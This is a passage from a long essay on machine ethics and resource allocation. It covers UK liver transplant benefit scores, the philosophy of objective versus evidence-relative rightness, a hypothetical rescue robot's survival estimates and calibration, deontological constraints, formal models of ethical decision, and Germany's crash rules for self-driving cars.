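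The five-year limit would remain even with a perfect M1. Two American analyses suggest the effect of a longer horizon, but they disagree about the youngest patients. *Achieving more equitable allocation of donor liver grafts*, a conference abstract, predicts a lifetime gain of 23.1 years for a recipient aged 30 and 13.8 for one aged 55. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had and had not received transplants, and found gains of 4.93 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.43 at 30 to 49, 6.30 at 50 to 69 and 3.67 from 70 upwards. In that analysis, the youngest adults gained less than the middle-aged because they lived longer without a transplant. The patients with and without transplants may have differed in other ways, and this analysis also counts survival only up to a limit, so it can't establish the lifetime gain. It suggests,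 though, that a longer horizon would help people in their thirties and forties more reliably than those in their twenties.

Measuring benefit over a lifetime can also lead to more deaths on the waiting list. In the abstract's simulations, a rule that maximised life-years gained 14.5 years per liver, against 9.5 to 12.9 under three versions of the American severity score. But 27.8% of patients died on the waiting list within six months, compared with about 22% under the severity scores. A compromise formula gained 14.2 years per liver and kept these deaths at 22.5%, so most of the benefit of a lifetime measure may be available without more patients dying while they wait.

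### Patients with liver cancer

The committee that monitors the scheme also became concerned that few named offers were going to patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer. A working group simulated liver allocation for 2018/19, with 1,194 registrations and 559 donors, under 14 versions of the models. It tracked deaths, life-years and how often a patient with this cancer ranked first.

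Part of the trouble seems to have come from how the scheme handled the year of registration. In the original M1 a patient's risk depended partly on that year, and the scheme treated all new patients as if they had registered in the earliest year of the data. For patients without cancer this was 2006, which had the highest estimated risk of any year. For cancer patients it was 2009, which had a lower estimated risk than 2010 or 2011. New patients without cancer therefore looked more urgent than they would have with another baseline year, and cancer patients tended to look less urgent. The yearly estimates were imprecise, especially for cancer. The choice of baseline year is not a moral reason to rank one patient above another.

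The group decided to put new patients in the most recent band of years instead, and NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates on 4 October 2022. In their joint submission, PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups requested an update on the change's effect.

A low number of offers to cancer patients doesn't prove a mistake, however. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues that these patients have had shorter waits and fewer deaths than others under existing allocation policies, and that a single benefit score could put both groups on the same scale. A critic who claims that the British score treated cancer patients wrongly needs evidence that it underestimated their benefit, or a reason to give them livers that would do more good for other patients.

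### A better measure or an equal rule

Critics often call the score biased, but they may want very different remedies. Some agree that livers should go where they do the most good but think the score measures that good badly. They can ask for better waiting-list predictions, a longer time horizon or some allowance for quality of life. In *NLOS*, PSC Support complains that the score doesn't adequately reflect the burden on people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts. That objection is consistent with an outcome-based standard, because suffering while waiting is also an outcome.

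The same charity also says that these patients lack equal access to transplants and wait longer. This can be a different objection, because a better measure wouldn't satisfy someone who believes that two equally ill people should have equal priority, whatever their ages. If a lifetime score sent the liver in the invented example to the patient of 30, that could satisfy a critic who wanted a better measure, but one who wanted equal treatment would now object on behalf of the patient of 62.

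More accurate prediction could even widen the disagreement. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers forecasts of how patients will behave after a transplant, and identifies their main advantage as getting more benefit from scarce livers. A designer who cared only about results would want to use such forecasts if they worked, but someone who thinks patients have an equal claim to treatment might still reject them.

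Officials have kept the score while looking for ways to improve it. Allen and colleagues promised that monitoring would continue and that any signs of disadvantage would be investigated. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (March 2025) invited patients to contribute to a formal review of whether the scheme should continue or change. The joint submission that followed asked for a refined algorithm to address the concern about age, and PSC Support later endorsed the review committee's recommendations for reducing the disadvantage to patients with PSC. The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 revised the rules for splitting livers and for how many offers a centre may hold, but kept the benefit score. Late that year NHS Blood and Transplant said its statisticians were helping to evaluate and implement any changes the review required.

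The same body has turned to a priority rule for hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the body announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts, after doctors and families protested that children were waiting five times longer than adults.

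## Judging by what happened or by what was known

A patient may die within a week of a liver transplant that was predicted to add years to their life. Some people would conclude that the liver went to the wrong patient, while others would ask only whether the prediction was sound when the surgeon accepted the offer. The first group is judging whether the choice was objectively right, meaning that it had the best actual result of all the available acts, and the second whether it was subjectively right, meaning that it was the best choice on the evidence at the time. Before the result is known (ex ante), people can judge only subjective rightness, but afterwards (ex post) they can judge either.

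Non-consequentialists must also choose between these tests. Zimmerman argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that any theory of duty can rank an agent's options, whether by their consequences or by how well they respect people's rights. Each theory must then say whether the agent should take the option that is in fact best or the one that seems best. Neither test requires the agent to choose by a particular method, so subjective rightness differs from Railton's subjective consequentialism, which does.

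### Choosing what is known not to be best

An example published by the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1991 shows that an agent who is unsure which act is objectively right should not always choose the one most likely to be right. *Moral Decision Guides* (Smith, 2022) discusses a version in which a doctor called Jill is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug B would partly cure him. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill's evidence gives each a 50% chance of being the cure. The values in the table are Zimmerman's.

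| Treatment | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jill knows that B is not the best treatment, because whichever of A and C is the cure would do John more good. If she wanted only the best chance of doing what is objectively right, she would pick A or C at random, and half of the patients she treated this way would die. Smith says virtually everyone agrees that a conscientious doctor would choose B. A machine programmed to take the option most likely to turn out best would never choose B.

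The miners case has the same structure. Donald Regan published a similar case in 1980, and Derek Parfit gave the miners version in an unpublished 1988 paper. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, but the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the right shaft, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one means five expected deaths, and blocking neither means one. The rescuers should block neither, although they know that blocking one of the shafts would save everybody.

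In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) imagines that the rescuers gamble on blocking shaft A and then discover that the miners were there. He holds that the rescuers still acted wrongly, because they exposed ten people to an irresponsible risk. It would be appropriate for them to feel guilty and for bystanders to blame them. He accepts that saving all ten was the best possible outcome, but denies that the rescuers therefore ought to have blocked shaft A.

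Andrić doesn't think that evidence settles every case in this way. When Oedipus killed a stranger on the road and later married a queen, he didn't know that they were his father and mother. Once he found out, he judged that both acts had been wrong all along, and Andrić finds that judgement natural. He leaves the tension between the two cases unresolved. One difference is that the rescuers knew they were uncertain and could allow for it, whereas Oedipus had no reason to suspect anything. A robot with probabilities for both people in a river is closer to the rescuers, while one that mistakes a child for luggage is closer to Oedipus.

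Philosophers disagree about whether the rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft. Some argue that they ought to, because either they objectively ought to block A or they objectively ought to block B. On this view, the rescuers could know that they objectively ought to block a shaft and also know that it would be foolish to try. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) rejects the inference, because one way of blocking a shaft is to block the wrong one, and nobody ought to do something that would kill everyone. An instruction to rescue whoever would survive has a similar problem, since a robot cannot follow it without knowing who that is.

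### The objectivist reply

Objectivists hold that whether an act is wrong depends on the facts of the situation, not on what the agent believes or has evidence for. In the best-known early defence of this view, G. E. Moore made rightness depend entirely on an act's actual results. Broad (1914) compared Moore's view with Bertrand Russell's, which brings in probable consequences, and found Moore's simpler but at first sight much more paradoxical. Moore reduced the paradox by separating wrongness from blame.

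Graham also separates wrongness from blame in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In his example, Chen can switch on a light to help Gomez look for her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that nothing else will happen, but someone has connected the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. Graham's objectivist says that it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, though nobody should blame her for it. If she refused to help for no good reason, she would deserve blame for not flipping it, even though flipping it would have been wrong. Graham thinks blameless wrongdoing is common. Someone who takes another person's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake violates the owner's right to it, but resentment would be out of place.

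The drug case is harder for objectivists, because Jill can see in advance that giving B is objectively wrong. As Smith reports, Graham replies that killing John would be a far more serious wrong than curing him only in part, so a conscientious doctor commits the smaller wrong to avoid risking the larger one. Smith objects that objectivism is based only on the actual facts and so includes no advice about risk. Graham has said that the advice comes from decision theory and concerns how to pursue one's goals. But then it would apply to Jill only if she had moral goals, and Smith points out that she morally ought to give John drug B even if she doesn't care about morality. Graham later tied the advice to the goals that Jill ideally ought to have. Smith answers that this reintroduces a moral standard and calls it rationality.

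Graham has a good reply to the related complaint that an objective theory is useless to anyone who lacks the facts. People who want only their own happiness can use a decision theory to act on their estimates of future pleasure and pain, even though their actual happiness doesn't depend on those estimates. A designer can do the same with an objective theory of rightness by having the robot compare expected values. Designers on both sides of the dispute could therefore write the same program. They would still disagree when the program makes a sensible choice and someone dies whom another choice would have saved. The objectivist would say the machine did the wrong thing but nobody is to blame.

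### Belief, evidence and fact

Zimmerman rejects both objectivism and the view that people ought to do whatever they believe is best. He changes the drug case so that drug A would in fact be best for John, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her favours C. If Jill asks which drug she ought to give, telling her that she ought to give A in one sense, B in another and C in a third doesn't help, because she can give only one. Zimmerman writes in *Living with Uncertainty* that obligation depends on the evidence, and if the facts or the agent's beliefs differ from it, "so much the worse for those facts and those beliefs". He therefore concludes that Jill ought to give C.

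He first proposes that people ought to do what is probably best. That would fail in Jackson's original case, where B is certainly not the best option, so he proposes instead that they ought to maximise expected value on the available evidence, subject to some refinements.

A robot's estimates can also differ from its evidence. Suppose its camera shows a girl moving vigorously in an air pocket, but a software fault makes the robot treat her as unconscious and give her an 11% chance of survival. The robot then makes the best choice based on that wrong estimate. It chose correctly if we judge it by its beliefs, or whatever in a robot corresponds to them, but wrongly if we judge it by its evidence. The camera footage could prove the mistake even if no one knew whether the girl would have lived.

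The weak point is the word "available". Zimmerman concedes in *Living with Uncertainty* that he has little to say about it, beyond distinguishing the evidence someone uses from the evidence the person can and ought to use. For a robot, the definition could decide the case. Its evidence might be limited to what its sensors recorded, or it might include a reading it had time to take but didn't, or accident records its maker held and never used. The wider the definition, the more judging the robot means judging the people who built it.

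### The river rescue with hindsight

To apply the objective test at the river, someone would have to know what would have happened to the girl if the robot had gone to her. Hajek notes in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* that the test requires this kind of knowledge for any act. Only the act that someone performs has consequences, so calling it the best means comparing its results with those that other acts would have had.

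The robot's figures allow a partial comparison. The calculation again assumes that the person left behind drowns, and also that the two chances are independent, so that whether one person would survive a rescue doesn't affect whether the other would. The chance that only Spooner would survive a rescue is then 0.45 × 0.89, or 40.05%. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

| Who would survive if rescued | Probability | Lives saved by going to Spooner | Lives saved by going to the girl |
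|---|---|---|---|
| Only Spooner | 40.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Only the girl | 6.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 4.95% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 48.95% | 0 | 0 |

Before the rescue, there was a 6.05% chance that going to Spooner would save fewer lives than going to the girl. Once he survived, that chance fell to zero, because going to the girl would have saved at most one life, hers instead of his. Even an observer who knew everything about the crash could not show that the robot's choice saved fewer lives, so Spooner's complaint must rest on something else.

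The girl probably had more years ahead of her than Spooner, but trying to save her would have led to more years of life only if she would have survived the rescue. Given that Spooner lived, the chance that she would have survived is 4.95 out of 45, or 11%. The charge that the robot's choice was objectively wrong is therefore probably false, even if the critic counts years of life.

Neither assumption is certain. Two people in the same cold river probably have linked chances, because a strong current or a slow rescue would harm both. If the link were as strong as possible, the girl could be saved only in cases where Spooner could be too. Her chance of having been saveable, given that he lived, would then be 11 out of 45, or about 24%, and the robot's choice could never save fewer lives than the alternative. The assumption that the person left behind drowns matters more. If Spooner could have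 climbed out alone, going to the girl might have saved two people, and the robot's choice could look worse in hindsight.

### Testing the estimates

A single rescue is almost no evidence of whether 45% was a good estimate. Spooner's survival is consistent with a true chance of 20% or 90%. To test a robot's estimates, its makers have to check its calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many cases. If robots rescue a large number of people they gave a 45% chance, about 45% of those people should survive.

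The test needs a large number of cases. In 100 such rescues, chance alone would usually put the number of survivors somewhere between 35 and 55, so a robot whose true success rate was 40% could easily pass. In 10,000 rescues the usual range would shrink to between 44% and 46%, but few kinds of accident are common enough to provide that many cases.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good choices. Suppose every accident involves one person with a 45% chance of surviving if rescued and one with an 11% chance, and a robot gives everyone the average, 28%. It has to choose between them by a coin toss, and 28% of the people it rescues survive, as it predicted. A robot that could tell the two apart would save 45 people in 100 accidents instead of 28. Estimates can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. If a robot underestimates children's chances and overestimates adults'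 chances equally, the errors may cancel out in the total, so its makers need to check each group separately.

A harder problem is that when nobody attempts a rescue, nobody can find out whether it would have worked. This makes some errors much easier to find than others. A robot that overestimates heavy adults' chances of survival will keep trying to rescue them, and the records will show that many of them died. But if it underestimates children's chances, it will keep leaving them behind, so there will be no rescues to show that its estimate was wrong.

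Accidents with only one victim help check low estimates, because the robot then goes to the person however poor the odds. But a child alone in a pond may differ from a child in a submerged car. Post-mortem examinations can sometimes establish that a victim was dead before the robot arrived, but they can rarely establish that a victim who was still alive would have survived if rescued. The makers could also have robots toss a coin whenever two estimates were within a few points of each other. That would allow a fair comparison between people with nearly equal estimates, but not between a pair like Spooner and the girl. To test such pairs, robots would sometimes have to go to the person with the 11% chance, and if the estimates were right, 34 more people would be expected to die in every 100 such trials. Few people would allow this experiment, so some doubt about the girl's 11% would remain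 even after years of record-keeping.

### Bad luck, bad estimates and careless designers

Suppose that Spooner had died as well. By the robot's own figures, this would happen in 55% of such rescues. People would probably have judged the robot more harshly, since experiments suggest that the public judges machines largely by results, but its choice and its evidence would have been the same. If its estimates were sound, the deaths would have been bad luck. Going to the girl instead would still have had only an 11% chance of saving her, assuming that her chances were independent of Spooner's.

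A bad estimate is a fault in the robot's reasoning or data, while carelessness is a fault in people. A robot that gives the girl an 11% chance of survival when the evidence supports 50% has made an error, even if Spooner lives and nobody ever finds out. A company is careless if it tests its robots only on adult dummies and then sells them to a seaside town, but not if it tests thoroughly and misses a defect that no reasonable test would have caught. The careless company's robots may still happen to estimate children's chances correctly. So what the designers knew when they wrote the program is a separate question from what the robot could detect at the river.

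Zimmerman's own view makes careless designers hard to blame. He holds that people are to blame for what they do in ignorance only if the ignorance results from something they did believing it was wrong, which he thinks is rare. A designer who never thought of testing for children would therefore usually escape blame. One reply, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, is that ignorance doesn't excuse people who would have done the same thing had they known. If the company would have sold the robot to meet a deadline even if it had known of the danger, its failure to test made no difference to what it did.

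Results also seem to affect how much blame carelessness deserves. In 1976 Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams drew attention to this problem, called moral luck, in which people's moral standing appears to depend on things outside their control. One of Nagel's examples is a drunk driver who swerves onto the pavement. He is reckless whether or not anyone is there, but he will blame himself far more if he kills a pedestrian. Two robot companies could likewise skip the same test, and a child might drown because of one company's robot while the other company's robots never meet a child. Someone who judges only by what was known should find the companies equally at fault. It is still reasonable to demand more from the company whose robot left the child to drown, since it has a family to compensate, but a regulator who wants to prevent deaths should act against the other company without waiting for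 its robots to cause one.

Williams considered a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander will not, which Williams called agent-regret, and people would think less of him if he shrugged it off. A robot of the kind in the film presumably feels nothing, so if anyone ought to feel agent-regret about the girl, it would be the people who built the robot or sent it out.

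The philosopher Linda Eggert rejects what she calls the "bad luck approach", the view that when a machine harms someone and no human was at fault, the victim has simply been unlucky. On this view, being hit by a self-driving car is morally no different from being struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. Eggert objects that an innocent person has a right not to be harmed, and that overriding this right should have consequences that a lightning strike doesn't, such as a duty to compensate. She admits that this is puzzling, because people usually think that violating a right means breaching a duty, and a machine that cannot understand duties doesn't seem to have any. The victim of such a machine is neither quite like someone hit by a reckless driver nor quite like someone hit by a trolley that the wind set rolling.

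Her argument relies on the conviction that the machine violated a right, so it will not persuade someone who doubts that from the start. It is more convincing as a point about compensation. People chose to put the machine on the road and they benefit from its being there, and neither is true of lightning. The argument applies less easily to the river, where the robot didn't put the girl in danger. She was wronged only if she had a claim to be rescued ahead of Spooner, or if carelessness denied her a fair comparison with him.

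The law of war has a rule that commanders' deadly decisions should be judged on the information available to them at the time. In late 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic, retreating through northern Norway and expecting Soviet troops to pursue him, ordered the evacuation of civilians and the destruction of anything that might shelter or help the enemy. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction may well have been unnecessary. It convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one, because the situation as it appeared to him at the time could honestly have led him to think the destruction necessary. Several states, including Britain and Germany, have since declared that they will judge commanders by this standard.

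An objectivist can accept the Rendulic rule because it concerns guilt, and the tribunal allowed that Rendulic might have made the wrong decision. The British declaration refers to information "reasonably available". That is closer to Zimmerman's standard than to a test of honest belief, and it gives less protection to a commander who doesn't look for information. In one respect the rule is easier to apply to an autonomous system than to a general, because logs can record what the system's sensors detected and which estimates it computed. But the rule assumes that the person who has the information also makes the decision. An autonomous weapon has the information about the target it selects but cannot stand trial, and the commander who launched it an hour earlier may know nothing about that target.

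## Rules against killing and the crash rules for self-driving cars

Counting only lives lost makes killing someone as bad as failing to save them. A robot that drives over a girl gets the same score as one that fails to reach her before she drowns, because one person dies in each case. The difference matters a great deal to deontologists and in most legal systems. The main constraints deontologists defend depend on who causes a death and on whether the death serves as a means to something else.

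### Killing, using and adding up

Philosophers usually explain these constraints with two cases about a runaway trolley, or tram. In one, which Philippa Foot published in 1967, the driver can stay on course and kill five people or turn onto a side track and kill one. In the other, someone on a footbridge can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) reports that in polls and experiments about 90% of people would turn the trolley and about 90% would refuse to push the man. Both acts kill one person to save five, so the number of lives can't explain why people treat them differently.

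Foot explained this by arguing that the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to save. The driver will kill somebody either way, so he should kill as few people as possible. The person on the footbridge kills nobody by standing still, so pushing the man would break the stronger duty to fulfil the weaker one. One reason to rank the duties this way is that a killer takes a life the victim would otherwise have kept, whereas someone who fails to help leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had been there. If the two duties were equally strong, it would be acceptable for a surgeon to kill a healthy patient whose organs would save five others.

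Deontologists don't count every act that leads to a death as a killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rescuer roped to someone who is about to fall and drag the rescuer down too. Many deontologists would let the rescuer cut the rope, because doing so only hastens a death that was about to happen anyway. Some would also let doctors disconnect a patient from a life-support machine if the same doctors had connected it and could justifiably have given it to another patient. Critics answer that these distinctions have no moral weight, and that someone who could easily prevent a death is as much to blame for letting it happen as for causing it.

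The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, forbids anyone to intend a grave harm, such as an innocent person's death, whether as an end or as a means. It may permit an act that causes the same harm as a foreseen side effect if the good achieved is great enough. The large man's death would be a means, because his body would stop the trolley. The death of the worker on the side track would be a side effect, because the five would survive even if he jumped clear. Defenders of the doctrine usually argue that people who aim at an evil, even for a good purpose, are more deeply involved in it than people who only foresee it.

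Intention is hard to identify in a machine. Some deontologists avoid the problem by starting from a right not to be used for other people's benefit without consent. They ask whether the victim's body, labour or talents were needed to produce the benefit, whatever the agent intended. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man turns the trolley because he hates the worker on the side track, knowing that he will also save five people. His act is wrong if judged by his intention, but permissible if judged by whether he used the worker. A programmer could check whether a planned manoeuvre uses the victim in this sense by deleting the victim from the simulation and seeing whether the other people would still be saved.

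In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave a more general reason for limiting what a calculation can justify. He argued that utilitarians choose for a whole society in the way that it makes sense for one person to choose for themselves. Someone who accepts a painful operation now is compensated by years of health later, but not if the health goes to someone else. Adding up benefits across people leaves out this difference, and so ignores what philosophers call the separateness of persons.

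Deontologists can also use this objection to answer an old puzzle about their view. If killing is so bad, it seems odd to forbid someone to kill one person when that would prevent five other killings. They can reply that each wrong is done to a particular person and that nobody suffers the total. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if deaths can't be added together, five deaths are no worse than one, and the trolley driver has no reason to turn towards the side track. Several deontologists are still trying to explain why the number of deaths matters without adding deaths together.

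### Why the river rescue breaks none of these rules

The robot kills nobody at the river, which is why the first deontological verdict allowed it to rescue either person. The other constraints don't change that verdict. The girl's death doesn't help Spooner, who would have been just as easy to save if her car had been empty. Rawls's objection to adding together different people's benefits has little force here, because there is one person on each side. It would matter only if the robot also counted the grief of relatives and friends.

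The constraints would apply if the story were slightly different. If the robot could reach Spooner only by climbing over the girl's car and pushing it underwater, it would kill her as a side effect, and saving one person is hardly a large enough good to justify killing another. If it used her body as a float to reach him, it would be using her as a means, which the doctrine of double effect forbids however good Spooner's chances were. The case is harder to classify if the robot took hold of the girl and then let go to help Spooner. It would be withdrawing its own help, which many deontologists treat as closer to failing to save her than to killing her.

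### A car that could swerve

A self-driving car differs from the rescue robot because the car itself is the danger. Suppose its brakes fail with five pedestrians in the road ahead and one bystander on the pavement, and it can either stay in its lane or swerve towards the bystander. If only the number of lives matters, the car should swerve, because that endangers one person instead of five.

Wright argues that a car that must either hit five people or swerve into a bystander breaks a duty not to kill whichever it does, like Foot's trolley driver. Anyone who drives has a duty to drive safely, and a driver who could safely change lanes but carried on into five stranded people would clearly have broken it. Wright therefore rejects the view that the car would kill the bystander by swerving but only let the five die by staying on course.

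The doctrine of double effect doesn't forbid swerving into the bystander either. The five would survive even if the car swerved onto an empty pavement, so the bystander's death would be a side effect of saving them, and one death to save five may be proportionate. Anyone who thinks the car must not swerve needs another rule, for example that a vehicle may not shift the danger it creates onto people who had no part in it.

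### Three standards written as code

Programmers who want a machine to follow such rules must state them precisely enough for a computer to apply. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) presents formal models of utilitarianism, deontology and double effect. Each situation is a list of facts, each with two possible values, such as "five people are alive" or "five people are dead". A decision leads to an event that changes some of the facts, and each model then classifies the decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

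The utilitarian model compares the results of two decisions. It accepts a decision only if that decision has the preferable set of good facts and also the preferable set of bad facts. The deontological model ignores results and accepts any decision whose nature the designer has labelled good or neutral. The model of double effect accepts a decision only if it meets three conditions:

- The decision itself is good or neutral.
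- No bad fact is a means to a good one.
- The bad facts are proportionate to the good ones.

Bonnemains and colleagues ran the models on a wartime case of their own. A drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can continue to the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

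| Decision | Utilitarian, with people ranked above goods | Deontological | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the missile | Acceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Depends on how the model compares sets of facts |

The utilitarian verdict depends on a ranking that the designers had to supply. Without it, the model can't compare harm to civilians with the loss of a factory, so both decisions are undetermined. The ranking places every fact about people above every fact about goods, so a bruise to one civilian outweighs the loss of any number of factories. The deontological model accepts both decisions because the designers labelled both good, and it can't choose between them.

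The strangest result comes from double effect, which forbids blocking the missile because the drone's destruction, a bad fact, is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues notice that their model forbids self-sacrifice, and ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. The problem arises because the model treats every bad fact as an evil that nobody may intend. The traditional doctrine concerns grave wrongs such as killing the innocent, and wrecking a drone isn't one of them. If the second condition covered only harm to people, the model would permit blocking the missile, since doing so already meets the other two conditions.

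The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how a programmer compares the good facts with the bad ones. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, but not to saving the drone. If each bad fact only has to be proportionate to some good fact, the decision passes because of the factory. If every good fact must have some bad fact proportionate to it, the decision fails because of the drone. The doctrine of double effect does not specify which comparison to use.

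The constraints do little to decide whom the robot should rescue from the river. The models treat all lives as equal and all results as certain, so they cannot take into account the robot's probabilities of 45% and 11%. If the designer labels both rescues good, the utilitarian model returns "undetermined" for each, because neither life is preferable. The other two models accept both rescues.

Whether the car may swerve depends on how its designer classifies swerving. If the designer calls it neutral, double effect accepts it, because the bystander's death isn't a means and one death is proportionate to five lives saved. If the designer calls it bad, both the deontological model and double effect reject it. But double effect also rejects staying in the lane, because five deaths are out of proportion to one life saved. In the footbridge case, the published model of double effect likewise rejects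 both pushing the man and doing nothing, so a machine that obeyed it strictly would have no permitted option. The traditional doctrine, however, mainly restricts what people do and would let the person on the footbridge stand still.

Bonnemains and colleagues add that even facts from sensors involve human choices, because people select and calibrate the sensors and decide what counts as relevant. They conclude that a machine should consult several ethical frameworks. That would give it a wider view, but the designer would still have to decide what it does when the frameworks disagree.

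### Duties that a state may enforce

Wright thinks public law should decide, and bases this on Kant's distinction between duties of right and duties of virtue. Duties of right, such as the duty not to kill or the duty to perform a contract, may rightfully be enforced by others. Nobody may enforce duties of virtue, such as the duty to help others, and people can dispute what they require in a particular case. Wright wants machines to follow duties of right first and opposes programming them with popular preferences, such as those for sparing women or people of high status in the Moral Machine survey.

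Duties of right suit machines in some ways. They concern only outward conduct, so a machine can fulfil them without a good motive, or any motive. They also tend to be more precise, so a programmer can more easily write code for a statute requiring drivers to give assistance after a crash than for a general duty to be helpful.

On the footbridge, the large man has a legal right not to be killed to help others, and this right outranks any private judgement that five lives matter more than one. The trolley driver has legal duties not to kill the one and not to kill the five, so putting law above private ethics doesn't settle what the driver should do. Wright first calls it rational to violate as few rights as possible, but then questions this because the person who dies could complain of being wronged in either case. Wright concludes that a legislature or court must resolve the conflict, and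 that different jurisdictions may resolve it differently as long as each respects everyone's equal freedom.

A machine governed by law must also handle conflicting laws. In Wright's example, traffic rules require drivers to stop at stop signs and forbid them to stop in front of military bases, but an official puts a stop sign in front of a base. Standard deontic logic, a formal system for reasoning about duties, rules out conflicting duties, so it can't describe this driver's problem. Wright prefers systems that can represent the conflict and then resolve it, either by letting one rule override another or by explicitly revising the rules.

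The proposal has an obvious advantage for a product sold to millions of people who disagree about ethics, but it gives much less guidance on what the law should be. One legislature could require rescue robots to go to the person with the best chance of survival, and another could require them to rescue children first. If both laws were legitimate, a robot would act rightfully by following whichever applied. Anyone who thought it had saved the wrong person would have to complain to the legislature.

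### The German rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing such law. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, with members from philosophy, law, the churches and the car industry. The report of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) sets out 20 rules. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animals and property when harm is unavoidable. The commission knew that this could have bad results if, for example, damage to a road tanker caused an oil spill or a crash cut off a city's power. It adopted the rule anyway, because cars could follow it with existing technology and it would do the most good in most crashes.

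The commission says in rule 8 that a genuine choice between one human life and another depends on the particular situation, and that nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a human driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. Courts make such judgements afterwards, taking special circumstances into account, and the commission doubts that programmers could turn them into general instructions in advance.

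Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

The ban on offsetting seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries. The Ethics Commission explains the ban by citing a 2006 judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which would have allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because that treats them as mere instruments. Programming cars to cause injury rather than death, and fewer casualties rather than more, could still be compatible with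 human dignity if it lowered every road user's risk equally before anyone knew who the victims would be.

A self-driving car's crash program may base its choices on the number of casualties but not on who they are. It may steer the car towards a crash with one expected injury instead of three, but it may not favour an adult over a child or a fit person over a frail one. The program has to be justified by making everyone safer. That condition is hard to meet exactly, because a car that avoids larger groups gives less protection to someone who always cycles alone.

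Under the fourth principle, the car whose brakes have failed may not swerve into a bystander on the pavement to save five people. The commission was less sure what should happen when everyone is already in danger, for example if the car is bound to hit one of two groups. It thought it reasonable to require the course that kills the fewest people, but its members didn't fully agree and recommended further study.

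It also considered a car on a hillside road that can avoid a group of children only by driving over a cliff. Its members refused to require passengers to sacrifice themselves, but they also held that people involved in traffic must not sacrifice the uninvolved. These principles conflict if children playing in the road count as uninvolved, but if they count as road users, the car need not put their safety ahead of the passenger's.

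The commission wrote Rule 9 for cars, and it would be hard to apply at the river. The robot's estimates would depend partly on age and physical constitution, even though it doesn't favour adults as such. Read strictly, the rule might forbid the robot to use its two percentages at all. A more lenient reading would let it use those features to predict survival but not to decide whose survival matters more.

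In 2021 Germany passed an act on autonomous driving that added section 1e to its Road Traffic Act. According to the Library of Congress (2021), an autonomous vehicle must be able to obey traffic law on its own and must have an accident-avoidance system. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal-risk state. The official text published by juris defines this as stopping in the safest possible place with hazard lights on.

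Section 1e(2) requires the accident-avoidance system to aim to avoid and reduce damage. When harm to some legally protected interest is unavoidable, the system must consider how important each interest is and put human life first. When it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weight those lives further by personal characteristics.

The act therefore turned rule 7 and the first principle of rule 9 into law. It doesn't specify whether a car may hit one person to spare five, and it leaves out the commission's rule about uninvolved people. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. A manufacturer could comply with section 1e and still have to choose between the two programs that divided the commission.

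The German framework is still in use. In its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the Bundesregierung planned to begin with autonomous vehicles in fixed operating areas. The detailed rules for approving and operating them are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance that parliament last amended by a law of 12 May 2026. In a 2026 paper, the Bundestag's research service still describes Germany as an international pioneer in this area of law.

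### The careful and competent driver in Britain

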